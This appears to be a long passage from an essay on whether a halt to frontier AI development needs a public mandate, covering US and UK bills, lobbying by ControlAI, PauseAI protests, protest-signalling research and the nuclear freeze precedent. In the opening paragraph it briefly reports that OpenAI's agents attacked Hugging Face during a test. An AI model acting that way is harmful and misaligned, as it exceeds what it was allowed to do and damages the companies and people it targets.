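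Two bills in Congress would supply some of the missing legal authority. The AI Kill Switch Act, which remained in committee in late November, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down very large AI systems after certain incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), the bill covers only systems that are offered to other people and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It might therefore not cover the breach that preceded it, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July during a test, using an unreleased model. It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered Fable, which was three days old.

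The American AI Security Act handles delay better. Developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, and the agency would have 30 days to evaluate them, with one possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Officials therefore could not block a model simply by doing nothing. But an overworked agency might let a dangerous model through, so how well the rule works would depend on the NSA's staffing.

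### When the experts disagree

Acting ahead of public opinion is easiest to justify when experts agree about the danger. Experts disagree about AI risk, so officials who consult only the worried ones, or only the unworried ones, in effect make the decision by choosing whom to consult.

A 90-day halt is long enough to settle some disagreements. In June, one question was whether Fable could do anything that weaker models could not. Anthropic gave the task from Amazon's report to eight other models, and all of them produced the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but an independent laboratory could repeat the test in days. But three months of testing today's models would probably not change most experts' views on whether a future superintelligence would kill everyone.

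The response to ozone depletion is an encouraging precedent for AI, because experts were unsure then too. Official American estimates of how much of the ozone layer CFCs would eventually destroy fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2 and 4% in 1984. A year later, British scientists reported a huge seasonal hole over Antarctica that none of the models had predicted. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before researchers had firmly established the hole's cause. They would have acted later if they had waited for experts to agree, and might not have acted at all if they had trusted the lowest estimate.

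American officials could act during that dispute because Congress had settled in 1977 how much proof was enough. Scientists had to show only that CFCs could reasonably be expected to destroy the ozone layer, not that they were doing so. Congress could do the same for AI by specifying the tests to be used and which results would trigger or end a temporary halt. Experts would then report whether a system had met the standard. Setting the standard requires deciding how much risk of catastrophe people should have to accept in exchange for better medicine and cheaper goods, and computer scientists have no more authority to decide that than anyone else.

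## What insider lobbying can and cannot authorize

Legislators can set a standard for halting dangerous AI only if somebody explains the danger to them, and much of that explaining is insider lobbying. Premise 3, that insider lobbying cannot produce a public mandate, is true almost by definition. But critics of lobbying often make the stronger claim that private persuasion undermines a law's legitimacy even if a legislature passes it properly. They may object that lobbying is unequal, that it is secret, or that it commits nobody to anything in public.

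### Unequal, hidden and uncommitted

Lobbying gives some people far more influence than others. Between October 2024 and December 2025, British ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, according to official disclosures compiled by lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all groups from outside the industry had 28 combined.

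This should trouble anyone who, like Christiano, bases democratic authority on an equal say. The figures are much worse for AI companies than for their critics, but the critics have had privileged access too. In 2023, some of the staff advising Congress on AI held fellowships paid for by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI catastrophe that gets most of its money from one billionaire couple. Still, unequal access cannot by itself make a law illegitimate, because almost every law begins with people who had better access than most. Unequal access does more damage when officials hear only one side, because they are then unlikely to notice the flaws in that side's argument.

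Lobbying is also often hidden, which prevents opponents from hearing and answering the arguments. British ministers publish their official meetings, but MPs don't have to, and the public has no record of what companies discuss with ministers' political advisers. A lobbyist can hide her reasons too. Suppose she wants a halt to frontier training, but asks a minister only for a law on safety tests and talks only about fraud. If the minister agrees, he has approved safety tests, but nobody has approved or even considered a halt.

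Finally, lobbying creates no public commitment. A minister persuaded in private can later reverse his position, and voters cannot hold him to a promise he never made to them. This is the only complaint that concerns mandates. Equal access and full disclosure would make lobbying fairer, but they would not give the public a vote.

### Ngo's warning about seeking power

AI safety advocates have argued among themselves about whether their reliance on inside influence would backfire. Richard Ngo (2024), who worked at OpenAI at the time, called their community "structurally power-seeking" in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. He meant that its members tend to act in ways that significantly increase their power, whatever their motives. They raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, favour people who share their worries for jobs and grants, and try to keep some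 research secret. He thought they did this more than most advocacy groups because they feel great urgency, judge actions by results, and focus on elites.

Outsiders cannot see motives, so they judge a policy partly by who would gain power from it. Ngo argues that this is sensible because people often invent good reasons for seeking power. Advocates should therefore expect resistance even when their arguments are sound. His examples of this resistance include hostile journalism, criticism of billionaire funding, and a movement of "accelerationists" who want open-source AI and rapid progress. He also expected the struggle to get harder as AI became more important and drew in people who were extremely good at winning power struggles.

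Ngo recommended putting more weight on legitimacy by informing the public and designing ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power through AI. He also wanted advocates to care more about decision-makers' competence and less about whether they already shared the advocates' fears. This is a practical argument about perceived legitimacy. Ngo said repeatedly that seeking power might be justified and that he was pointing out a downside.

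Some readers objected that OpenAI was trying to build the most powerful technology in history while Ngo, its employee, was telling the people who wanted to restrain it to seek less power. Ngo answered that everyone already distrusted big companies for this reason. His employer's interests are a reason to check his argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong. Since leaving OpenAI, Ngo has become much harsher about the companies, and now says that they "heavily captured" AI safety. If he is right, the companies have also influenced the safety advocates who tried to influence them from the inside.

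Other readers doubted that the world resists power-seeking in general. One apparent counterexample is the Gates Foundation, which has enormous wealth and lobbies dozens of governments. Environmentalists, meanwhile, would probably have met resistance however modestly they behaved, because they wanted polluters to pay. On this view, people mainly resist policies that burden them, so an AI moratorium would provoke companies even if its supporters sought no power.

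The most important reply for premise 3 is that asking a government to act gives the asker very little power. Someone who designs a new regulator does not put herself in charge of it. Ngo answered that, in practice, safety rules would let people from the safety community decide which models companies could release. That depends on who gets the jobs. The designer has gained little if ministers appoint the regulators openly and Parliament can dismiss them, but outsiders have good reason to be suspicious if the lobbyists who proposed the agency go on to run it.

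One reader later gave the post no credit because he thought it underestimated polarization. He argued that in the American electoral system, any issue voters care about soon divides the parties, so advocates who gain public attention lose some bipartisan support. So far AI has divided the parties less than he feared. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that AI is less partisan in Congress than people might expect, and that several Republican senators are pressing for action. That could change if AI becomes a leading issue in a presidential election.

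### ControlAI and open lobbying

In February 2026 Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy of the campaign group ControlAI, made a different criticism of inside influence. He thought that inside advocates were not telling politicians what they themselves believed. Most politicians had never heard of superintelligence or the possibility that it could kill everyone, but policy groups kept to respectable topics because they feared the subject sounded too extreme to raise.

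Alfour described political change as four steps in which a campaigner gets someone's attention, informs them, persuades them to care, and helps them act. He considered persuasion the easiest step, since politicians already want to stay alive. He thought people in AI safety kept finding reasons to avoid talking plainly about extinction and what governments could do about it. Instead, they would test models, study how models work inside, or raise awareness of AI without mentioning either. He called this pattern "the Spectre" and thought groups that privately expected a catastrophe but did not say so were being dishonest.

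According to the head of a European think tank, about ten organizations sent a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had earlier signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, but the submission named no specific risk. The organizations hoped it would gain them access to officials, and feared that officials would stop reading if they came across a risk they did not believe in.

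Alfour's criticism is too broad if he means everyone who does technical work. A physicist may be more useful in a laboratory than in a minister's office, and campaigners need test results to show legislators. In a speech, the Welsh MP Ben Lake, who supports ControlAI, relied on experiments in which AI systems had behaved in worrying ways. But Alfour is right about candour, because officials cannot accept or reject the real reason for a proposal if they have been given a different one.

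ControlAI has tried to do what he recommends. Its staff email legislators they have never met, brief them about extinction risk, and ask them to sign a public statement. By March 2026 they had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to ControlAI (2026). In Britain about three people did most of this work. The group also helps citizens write to their MPs, but lgonza attributes only five to ten of its supporters among British lawmakers to the roughly 10,000 emails these citizens sent.

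This makes ControlAI the hard case for premise 3. It is lobbying, since its staff win support in private meetings. But it says openly what it wants, publishes the names of the people who agree, and has far less money and access than the companies it opposes. The complaints about secrecy and unequal influence largely don't apply to it, and its supporters have made at least some kind of public commitment.

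#### What the signatures show

In May 2026, the supporters listed under ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* included 44 members of the House of Commons, 44 of the House of Lords, 16 of the Scottish Parliament, 9 of the Welsh Parliament and 7 of the Northern Ireland Assembly. These add up to 120, slightly below the 125 the group reported that month. The Commons supporters were just under 7% of its 650 members. Voters can remove them, but the 44 Lords, more than a third of the 120, are unelected.

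The signatories agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. They call for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which the governing Labour Party had already promised, but they do not call for a ban. Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) that success would mean recognition of the threat, guardrails, and serious investment in Britain's own AI industry. Both supporters of a moratorium and people who want Britain to build more AI could sign the statement.

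Early in 2026, when the list had 112 names, a critic argued that it showed very little. He counted 35 MPs on it and looked up five at random. Only Lake had said anything he could find about superintelligence. The others had talked about fake sexual images or data centres, if they had mentioned AI at all. He found that 33 MPs had signed a parliamentary motion about the dangers of chatbots, so a few dozen signatures on a worried statement about AI might be easy to get. Alfour replied that the campaign had led to two debates in the House of Lords that January, one on a possible international moratorium, but the critic pointed out that the Lords debate several subjects every working day.

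lgonza's answer is to compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. It won its 125 supporters in 16 months, and roughly half the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Zero Hour, a climate campaign that asked for a similar commitment, took more than five years to win 246. ControlAI was therefore quick, although lgonza belongs to a group that works with it and openly declares the conflict of interest. But the comparison measures recruitment. Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask", which began in 2005, got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI has not yet won a law.

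Its supporters have since made more demanding requests. In March, 11 MPs proposed giving the government a "kill switch", a power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it would ban systems that could seriously damage British security by neutralizing or getting around the human authorities. The bill would also let officials monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could go into building such a system.

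More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. His government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel introduced the bill as an individual MP, not on behalf of the government. Such private members' bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

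The signatures are good evidence that many legislators will state the danger publicly once someone explains it to them. They are weak evidence that Parliament would vote for a halt, and no evidence of what voters want, since most of these politicians won their seats without mentioning superintelligence.

### What insiders have won and lost

PauseAI and others argue that policy made without public support does not last. People worried about AI had considerable inside influence from 2023 onwards, so we can now test that claim against their record.

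President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was insider lobbyists' largest early success in the United States. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The change of government best explains the repeal. The Republicans had promised it in their 2024 platform, while Biden had not campaigned on AI in 2020, so the repeal had a slightly better claim to voters' approval than the order did. Most Americans already wanted to slow AI down in 2023, but this did not protect the order. A statute would have been harder to remove, since Trump would have needed Congress. A strong public campaign might have helped to pass one, so a lack of organized support may have contributed to the repeal.

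The AI safety institutes had no more public support than the order, but they have survived. Britain's Conservative government set one up in November 2023, and the Biden administration announced an American one at about the same time. Labour kept the British institute after winning power in 2024. The Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in June 2026 it was among the agencies that judged whether Anthropic had fixed Fable. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and the British one put more emphasis on security. Still, governments of different parties wanted to know what the models could do, and the institutes were cheap and could not order companies to stop. Policies of that kind seem able to last without a mandate.

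In Europe, by contrast, an elected parliament approved the main law, the EU's AI Act, by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024. Safety groups had lobbied for it to cover general-purpose models, and companies had lobbied to weaken it. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Commercial pressure explains much of the delay. Companies complained about the cost, and politicians feared that Europe was falling behind. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late. The delay reveals little about a halt, because these duties have little to do with training frontier models.

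In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Voters had no part in that promise and no means of enforcing it. In February 2026 the company dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This exception points to competition as the cause. But a public mandate addressed to Anthropic alone would not have removed the pressure from its rivals, because that would have required a rule for all the companies.

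The industry's own appeals in 2026 had the same weakness. An industry letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. But Amodei needed a government for most of what he wanted, because companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, and no chief executive can negotiate with China on behalf of the United States.

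ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, rejected the proposal. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that slowing down "would do nothing" about the threat of extinction, and that governments must prohibit superintelligence everywhere. He goes too far, because the extra time could be used to improve safety methods or negotiate a treaty. But he is right that companies could slow down for a year and then build the same system.

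The companies got the White House Accord on Super Intelligence from the government. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a promise of internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to oversee safety. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has since strengthened it slightly by setting a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

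The obstacle to a stronger accord was a president who opposed binding rules. A lack of public support is an unlikely explanation, since Quinnipiac's September poll found overwhelming support for mandatory safety standards. Wiblin explains that even after the Democrats' victory in November, Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override his veto. More intense public concern might frighten enough Republican members into voting for an override. That gives some support to the practical argument for mobilization, but intense concern does not itself amount to authorization.

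British experience fits even less well with the claim that insiders fail because they lack a mandate. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Labour won a large majority, but more than two years later the government had still not introduced an AI bill in Parliament. One line in a long manifesto is a weak mandate, for the reasons Dahl gave. The safety institutes, which nobody had voted for, had even less of a mandate but carried on working.

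These cases suggest that a policy's legal form and its cost to companies affect its survival more than public authorization does. But most of the policies were modest, and none took away a product that millions of people used, so they cannot show whether a moratorium would survive without public backing.

### The reply that lobbying only informs

Defenders of lobbying can accept premise 3 and deny that it matters. They say a lobbyist supplies information and arguments, and the authority comes from the official who decides. An unelected barrister can persuade a judge without making the ruling less legitimate. Congress likewise learned about the ozone layer from unelected scientists, and its 1977 law was no less legitimate as a result.

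This reply works well for measures that need only ordinary authority. If Congress met the conditions for acting ahead of the public and passed a 90-day halt after private briefings from ControlAI, opponents could not dismiss the law because of who had suggested it. They could still complain that legislators had heard only one side, but legislators could fix that by hearing the other side at a public hearing, without waiting for a mass movement.

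The defence assumes that the official really decides. If nearly everyone a minister meets works for the industry, or if his advisers all come from one small network of worried researchers, he may be choosing freely among options somebody else has selected. Concealed aims cause a similar problem, since an official authorizes only what he has considered. Legislators who voted for a reporting rule in 2027 would not, by that vote, have approved the moratorium its drafters privately hoped to build on it in 2030.

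A lobbyist also cannot get more authority from officials than those officials have. A supportive MP can offer one vote in 650. A president can sign an executive order, but the next president may cancel it, as American presidents have done with climate commitments. Even persuading every current legislator in private would not provide the extra authority that an indefinite moratorium by treaty needs.

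Premise 3 therefore supports a much narrower conclusion than its defenders want. Lobbyists cannot authorize anything, but the legislature can authorize most laws itself. If a measure does need a public mandate, lobbyists can help it get one by persuading a party to campaign on it openly, as ControlAI's supporters could try to do at the next British election.

Lobbying would still be necessary even with a mandate. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite the NBC exit poll and write that American voters appear to have given lawmakers "a mandate to address AI policy". Even if they are right, a mandate to "address" AI leaves nearly every policy choice open. Voters did not choose between the three serious bills on frontier AI that were before members of Congress by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power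 to block dangerous models, but Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is much less prescriptive. Meanwhile, some incoming committee chairs were lobbying their own leaders against a special panel on AI because it would take the subject away from their committees.

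## Whether mass mobilization can produce a mandate

A marching crowd, like a group of lobbyists, cannot authorize a halt on the public's behalf. Premise 4, that mobilization can produce a mandate, therefore holds only if a movement can get politicians to hold a vote or fight an election on the question. That depends on how politicians respond to movements and on whether marchers want the same things as the rest of the public.

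### Why a legislator who agrees may do nothing

da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, believes it and then does nothing. Acting would mean fighting an industry that her own government is courting for investment, and her voters are not writing to her about it. They think this explains Saskia Bricmont's request for more public support, which she made at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares politicians to fund managers. A manager who loses money when everyone else does keeps his clients, but one who loses money alone goes out of business. In the same way, a legislator who turns out to be wrong about AI risks less if thousands of voters were wrong with her.

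The explanation is plausible, but the only evidence for it is one remark, reported in a post that asks readers for money to build the movement Bricmont wanted. Governments sometimes act without public pressure. One reader of the post cited the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. Fournes replied that a measure without a constituency can end as quickly as it began. But that order ended because Anthropic had satisfied officials, not for lack of public support.

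In the same month as the conference, about 300 people marched in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI, which organized the march with groups concerned about AI's present harms, calls it the largest AI safety protest so far. Only a handful of people came to its first protest, in May 2023. London has about nine million people, so a minister would have had to judge how widely the public shared the marchers' views.

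### What a politician can learn from a crowd

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, treats this as a problem of inference. Her model works as follows:

1. People have private information about whether a policy should change, and protesting costs them something.
2. Some extremists protest whatever their information tells them, in order to manipulate the political leader. Others stay at home, hoping to benefit if the leader decides without good information.
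3. Moderates who hardly mind which policy wins also stay at home, because protesting isn't worth the trouble.
4. The remaining moderates, whom Lohmann calls activist moderates, protest only if their information gives them a reason to.
5. The leader sees the total turnout, subtracts the extremists she would expect in any case, and changes the policy if the estimated number of activist moderates is above a threshold.

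If *T* people turn out and the leader expects *E* extremists, she acts when *T* − *E* is greater than some number *k*. Suppose the minister assumed that 250 of the 300 London marchers were extremists, who would have protested against AI companies whatever the evidence. She would count the other 50 as activist moderates, probably too few to affect policy. If 30,000 people had come and she assumed 5,000 were extremists, she would count 25,000 activist moderates and might well reconsider. A small protest can also be informative if the participants are people she did not expect, such as AI researchers marching against their own employers.

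The model shows why politicians can learn something from a protest that they don't learn from polls. Protesters show that they care because they give up a Saturday, whereas answering a pollster takes no effort. But the moderates who stay at home can vote too, and politicians learn almost nothing about them from the size of the crowd.

Politicians look at more than size. According to Tilly (2004), in *Social Movements, 1768-2004*, movements try to display four qualities:

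- **Worthiness**, through sober behaviour, neat clothes, or the presence of clergy and of mothers with children.
- **Unity**, through matching badges, banners and chants.
- **Numbers**, through full streets and long petitions.
- **Commitment**, through marching in bad weather or making visible sacrifices.

In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) tested Tilly's idea on 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 ministers. Each politician watched two invented television reports about a demonstration for better treatment of asylum seekers. The reports varied the number of marchers (about 500 or more than 5,000), whether they agreed on one message, whether some of them broke windows, and whether they planned to come back. Numbers and unity had the largest effects. Politicians who saw a large or united march found the issue more important, agreed more with the marchers and were more willing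 to act. Their existing views on asylum also mattered a great deal. Telling a researcher that one might ask a parliamentary question is also a much smaller step than passing a law.

Other Belgian research suggests that large protests mainly affect what politicians talk about. *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests* tested 1,003 local politicians and found that they were most responsive to peaceful protests, while large protests mostly influenced only a party's agenda. In *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest*, Walgrave and Vliegenthart studied 25 issues from 1993 to 2000 and found that demonstrations affected how much attention parliament and government gave an issue. The London march was smaller than even the small march in the experiment on national politicians, so it probably had little effect on the agenda beyond the press coverage it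 received.

### Revealing a majority or replacing it

Tilly thought that every social movement asserts popular sovereignty, the idea that public affairs should depend on the consent of the governed. But movements disagree about who "the people" are, and organizers work hard to make planned events look spontaneous. Wouters and Walgrave point out that a group with the majority behind it wants politicians to see public opinion accurately, while a minority group wants to look more popular than it is. Since both hold the same kinds of march, a politician cannot easily tell them apart by watching.

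A minority can also get its way without misleading anyone. Suppose two candidates have 48% of the vote each, and the other 4% will vote for whichever of them supports a moratorium. Both candidates have good reason to support it, even if most of the 96% mildly oppose it. The Anti-Saloon League used this method to campaign for national Prohibition, backing any candidate who would vote to ban alcohol, regardless of party. Ohio's legislature ratified the Prohibition amendment in January 1919. That November, Ohio's voters rejected the ratification by 479 votes out of about a million, although they had approved prohibition within the state a year earlier. The Supreme Court ruled that the legislature's decision stood. Nobody knows how a national vote would have gone, but Ohio's legislators had gone slightly further than the majority wanted.

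At other times a movement reveals a hidden majority. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. East Germans could not vote their government out, and the marches made public what many had kept to themselves. About 70,000 people marched on 9 October 1989, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. When East Germans voted freely in March 1990, a conservative alliance that wanted rapid unification with West Germany won 48%. Alliance 90, which brought together several dissident groups prominent in the autumn protests, won 2.9%. The marches had correctly shown that people wanted the regime gone, but the best-known dissidents were a poor guide to what people wanted instead.

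Politicians can check an AI movement's claims against polls. Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but far fewer choose a halt when the poll also offers safety standards as an option. A movement that demands binding safety rules therefore speaks for a majority that Congress has so far ignored, while one that demands a halt may speak for a minority.

Members of a mass movement could argue that they care more about the issue than other people do. Strong feeling is a fair reason for politicians to listen, and a democracy that ignored it would treat some minorities badly. But people who would lose from a halt to AI development, such as patients waiting for a cure, may feel just as strongly and have no organization. Politicians who respond only to organized groups do not give everyone an equal say.

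### Leicht's case against building a movement

In September 2025, Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that AI safety advocates should not try to organize the general public. He is also worried about AI policy, and objects to a movement because of what it would do to the cause.

#### Real support would look manufactured

Leicht thinks that public support for regulating AI already influences politicians because they believe it is spontaneous. A politician does not care much about an anti-AI group's 5,000 votes, but she may take its members as a sign of a much wider mood. If she then learns that donors concerned about AI safety paid to recruit them, they are weaker evidence of that mood. Opponents could also dismiss supporters who had never heard of the donors. In Lohmann's model, the politician would raise *E*, her estimate of how many people would have turned out whatever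 the facts.

Leicht's example is the Senate's 99–1 vote on 1 July 2025 to remove a federal ban on state AI laws from a Republican budget bill. As first proposed, the ban would have lasted ten years. Leicht credits grassroots opposition, which Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn voiced in Washington and which the ban's supporters could not answer. He thinks the supporters would have had an answer if AI safety groups had been organizing the populist right beforehand. PauseAI did campaign against the ban, but he considers its role too small beside Bannon's to have given the ban's supporters that answer.

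The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Blackburn had negotiated a compromise and then abandoned it, and once the ban was certain to fail, even its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. Many governors and state attorneys general of both parties had also opposed the ban, which would have taken power from them, so public anger was one of several causes. The dispute continued after the vote, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

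Leicht is right that politicians discount support they think somebody has bought. But Tilly found that social movements have depended on skilled organizers since the eighteenth century, so money and planning do not make a movement fake. Bannon himself is a professional organizer of opinion. A movement is genuine if the people who call their senators believe what they are saying, and publishing the names of its donors makes that easier to judge.

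#### A movement could not change its demands

Members of a movement commit to a particular demand, and some will feel betrayed if the leaders change it. Leicht argues that AI policy has to change constantly because the technology does. He thinks a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit of 10²⁵ training operations, would already have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying on the roads. Leaders of an AI movement would struggle to convince members that a new demand served the old purpose, because nobody can see the risk of extinction falling.

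PauseAI accepts part of this. Da Rui and Fournes write that a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and needs one clear demand. They call the pause an instrument and say they would back a better one, but they do not explain how thousands of supporters would come to agree on it. One solution is to demand an institution and let it set the numbers. Sanders and Casar's bill uses the 10²⁵ limit that Leicht considered out of date, but an official would adjust it every year.

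#### Other causes would take over

Leicht argues that a movement can only attract large numbers by drawing on feelings about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies in general. These causes are easier to explain than loss of control over AI, and they could end up setting the movement's direction, especially before a populist presidential election in 2028. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with popular laws that do nothing about extreme risks.

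A director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who came to the London march because of present harms "converged on the pause ask" at an assembly afterwards. An attendee disputes this, saying that people sat at tables of about eight and listed their worries, and that nobody seemed to change their mind. Before the march began, the organizing groups had agreed to demand a pause. The attendee also complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction.

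PauseAI has designed its structure to prevent such drift:

- National groups run their own campaigns but may not contradict the organization's stated mission, values and public positions.
- The central organization can withdraw a group's right to use the name.
- Every member signs a code of conduct, and local groups pass important press requests upward.
- PauseAI stays out of party politics and avoids associating itself with general hostility to AI.
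- It publicly breaks with anyone who advocates violence.

These rules may keep the message steady, but they make the movement less useful as evidence of what the public thinks. If the centre sets the demand and members can only accept it or leave, a politician can learn from the membership count how many people will tolerate the demand, but not what they would have chosen.

#### The whole field would take the blame

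Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates, but Leicht notes that this works only if people can tell the two apart. He expects opponents to blame every AI safety organization for a movement's worst moments, particularly if the organizations share donors. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the man police arrested had apparently posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public forum over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack at once, but it cannot choose who posts in an open forum.

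### Narrow groups or a broad coalition

Leicht would prefer narrow organizations that each speak for people with a particular interest in AI. His model is Encode, a youth group that has made progress on laws against sexual images of children. Artists could organize around copyright and workers around jobs. Such groups are harder to take over, and their mistakes do less damage to everyone else. They could win laws that protect artists or children, but their members would not have asked for a limit on training runs, let alone authorized one.

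Some campaigners want to mobilize people through concerns other than extinction. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whoever has organized voters will shape the result. He thinks protests about jobs, surveillance and data centres address symptoms of a problem that also worries people who fear extinction, which is that a few unaccountable billionaires are gathering enormous power. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners must "take side roads" to reach it, through parents' worries about their children and neighbours' worries about data centres. More direct appeals have not drawn crowds. A San Francisco march in March 2026 that asked AI company heads to pause if everyone else did attracted a couple of hundred people at most.

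Wouters and Walgrave's experiment suggests that a broad coalition would gain influence from its numbers and lose some from its disunity. Disunity is a more serious problem for a mandate. If 100,000 people march because of jobs, electricity bills, deepfakes and extinction, politicians can conclude that many people are unhappy with AI companies, but not that all 100,000 want a moratorium.

### What supporters need to know

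People authorize only what they have understood. PauseAI's campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" starts with unemployment and moves on to catastrophe. That is an honest way to start a conversation if campaigners discuss catastrophe before they count someone as a supporter of a pause. PauseAI's email tool lets a citizen write to a representative in under a minute, which helps increase participation but leaves little time to explain the downsides of a pause.

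Gavious and Mizrahi, who also use the Leipzig demonstrations as an example, argue that radical change often happens when organizers' signals lead politicians to misread the organizers' aims. If AI campaigners won a moratorium this way, the law would lack a mandate, because the politicians would have agreed to something else.

Exaggeration causes a similar problem. If a surgeon tells a patient that she will certainly die without an operation, but not that most of his colleagues put the risk at a few per cent, she has not given informed consent, even if he believes what he said. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have led MIRI's work, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean this literally and are entitled to argue for it. But a campaigner who repeats it on the doorstep should add that many experts think the chance of extinction is much lower, and that a halt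 might delay new medicines.

Discounting a mandate because of every exaggeration would be unreasonable, since no election would pass that test. Opponents of a moratorium will exaggerate too, for instance about how quickly China would take the lead. A fairer requirement is that each side has the time and means to answer the other before people decide. A vote at the end of a long public campaign can meet this requirement, but a petition signed on the street usually cannot.

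### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze is probably the closest precedent for a mass movement against AI development. It also concerned a technical subject, a possible catastrophe and a rival power that would have to stop at the same time. In 1980 the arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to check that the other had stopped. Local activists put the idea to voters and town meetings in New England, and by 1982 it was a national movement.

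| Event | Result | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration in New York, 12 June 1982 | As many as a million people took part | None |
| House of Representatives, August 1982 | A freeze resolution lost by 204 to 202 | None |
| State ballots, September to November 1982 | Voters in nine of ten states approved, with about 60% of all votes in favour | Advice to federal officials |
| House of Representatives, May 1983 | An amended freeze resolution passed by 278 to 149 | None without the Senate |
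| Senate, October 1983 | Senators set a freeze proposal aside by 58 to 40 | None |

The state ballots came closer to a public mandate than anything a movement against AI has achieved. About 18 million people voted on a clear question through a recognized procedure. In California, 52% approved a measure telling the governor to urge the president to propose a nuclear freeze that both sides could verify. Opponents had months to reply, and President Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest citizens. The FBI later reported that Soviet agents had tried to influence the movement but did not control it. Harold Willens, a wealthy businessman, led the California campaign. A movement's credibility can therefore survive accusations of manipulation and rich backers, contrary to what Leicht fears, at least if the movement can win a vote.

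But the voters had approved only advisory measures. Polls at the time found that around 70% of Americans favoured a freeze, yet most opposed one if the Soviet Union could cheat without being caught. Members of Congress could also please the movement and still fund new weapons. Three weeks after the House passed its freeze resolution, it voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. In 1984 the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, supported the freeze and lost 49 states. Many of Reagan's voters must have supported the freeze but cared more about the economy or Reagan himself.

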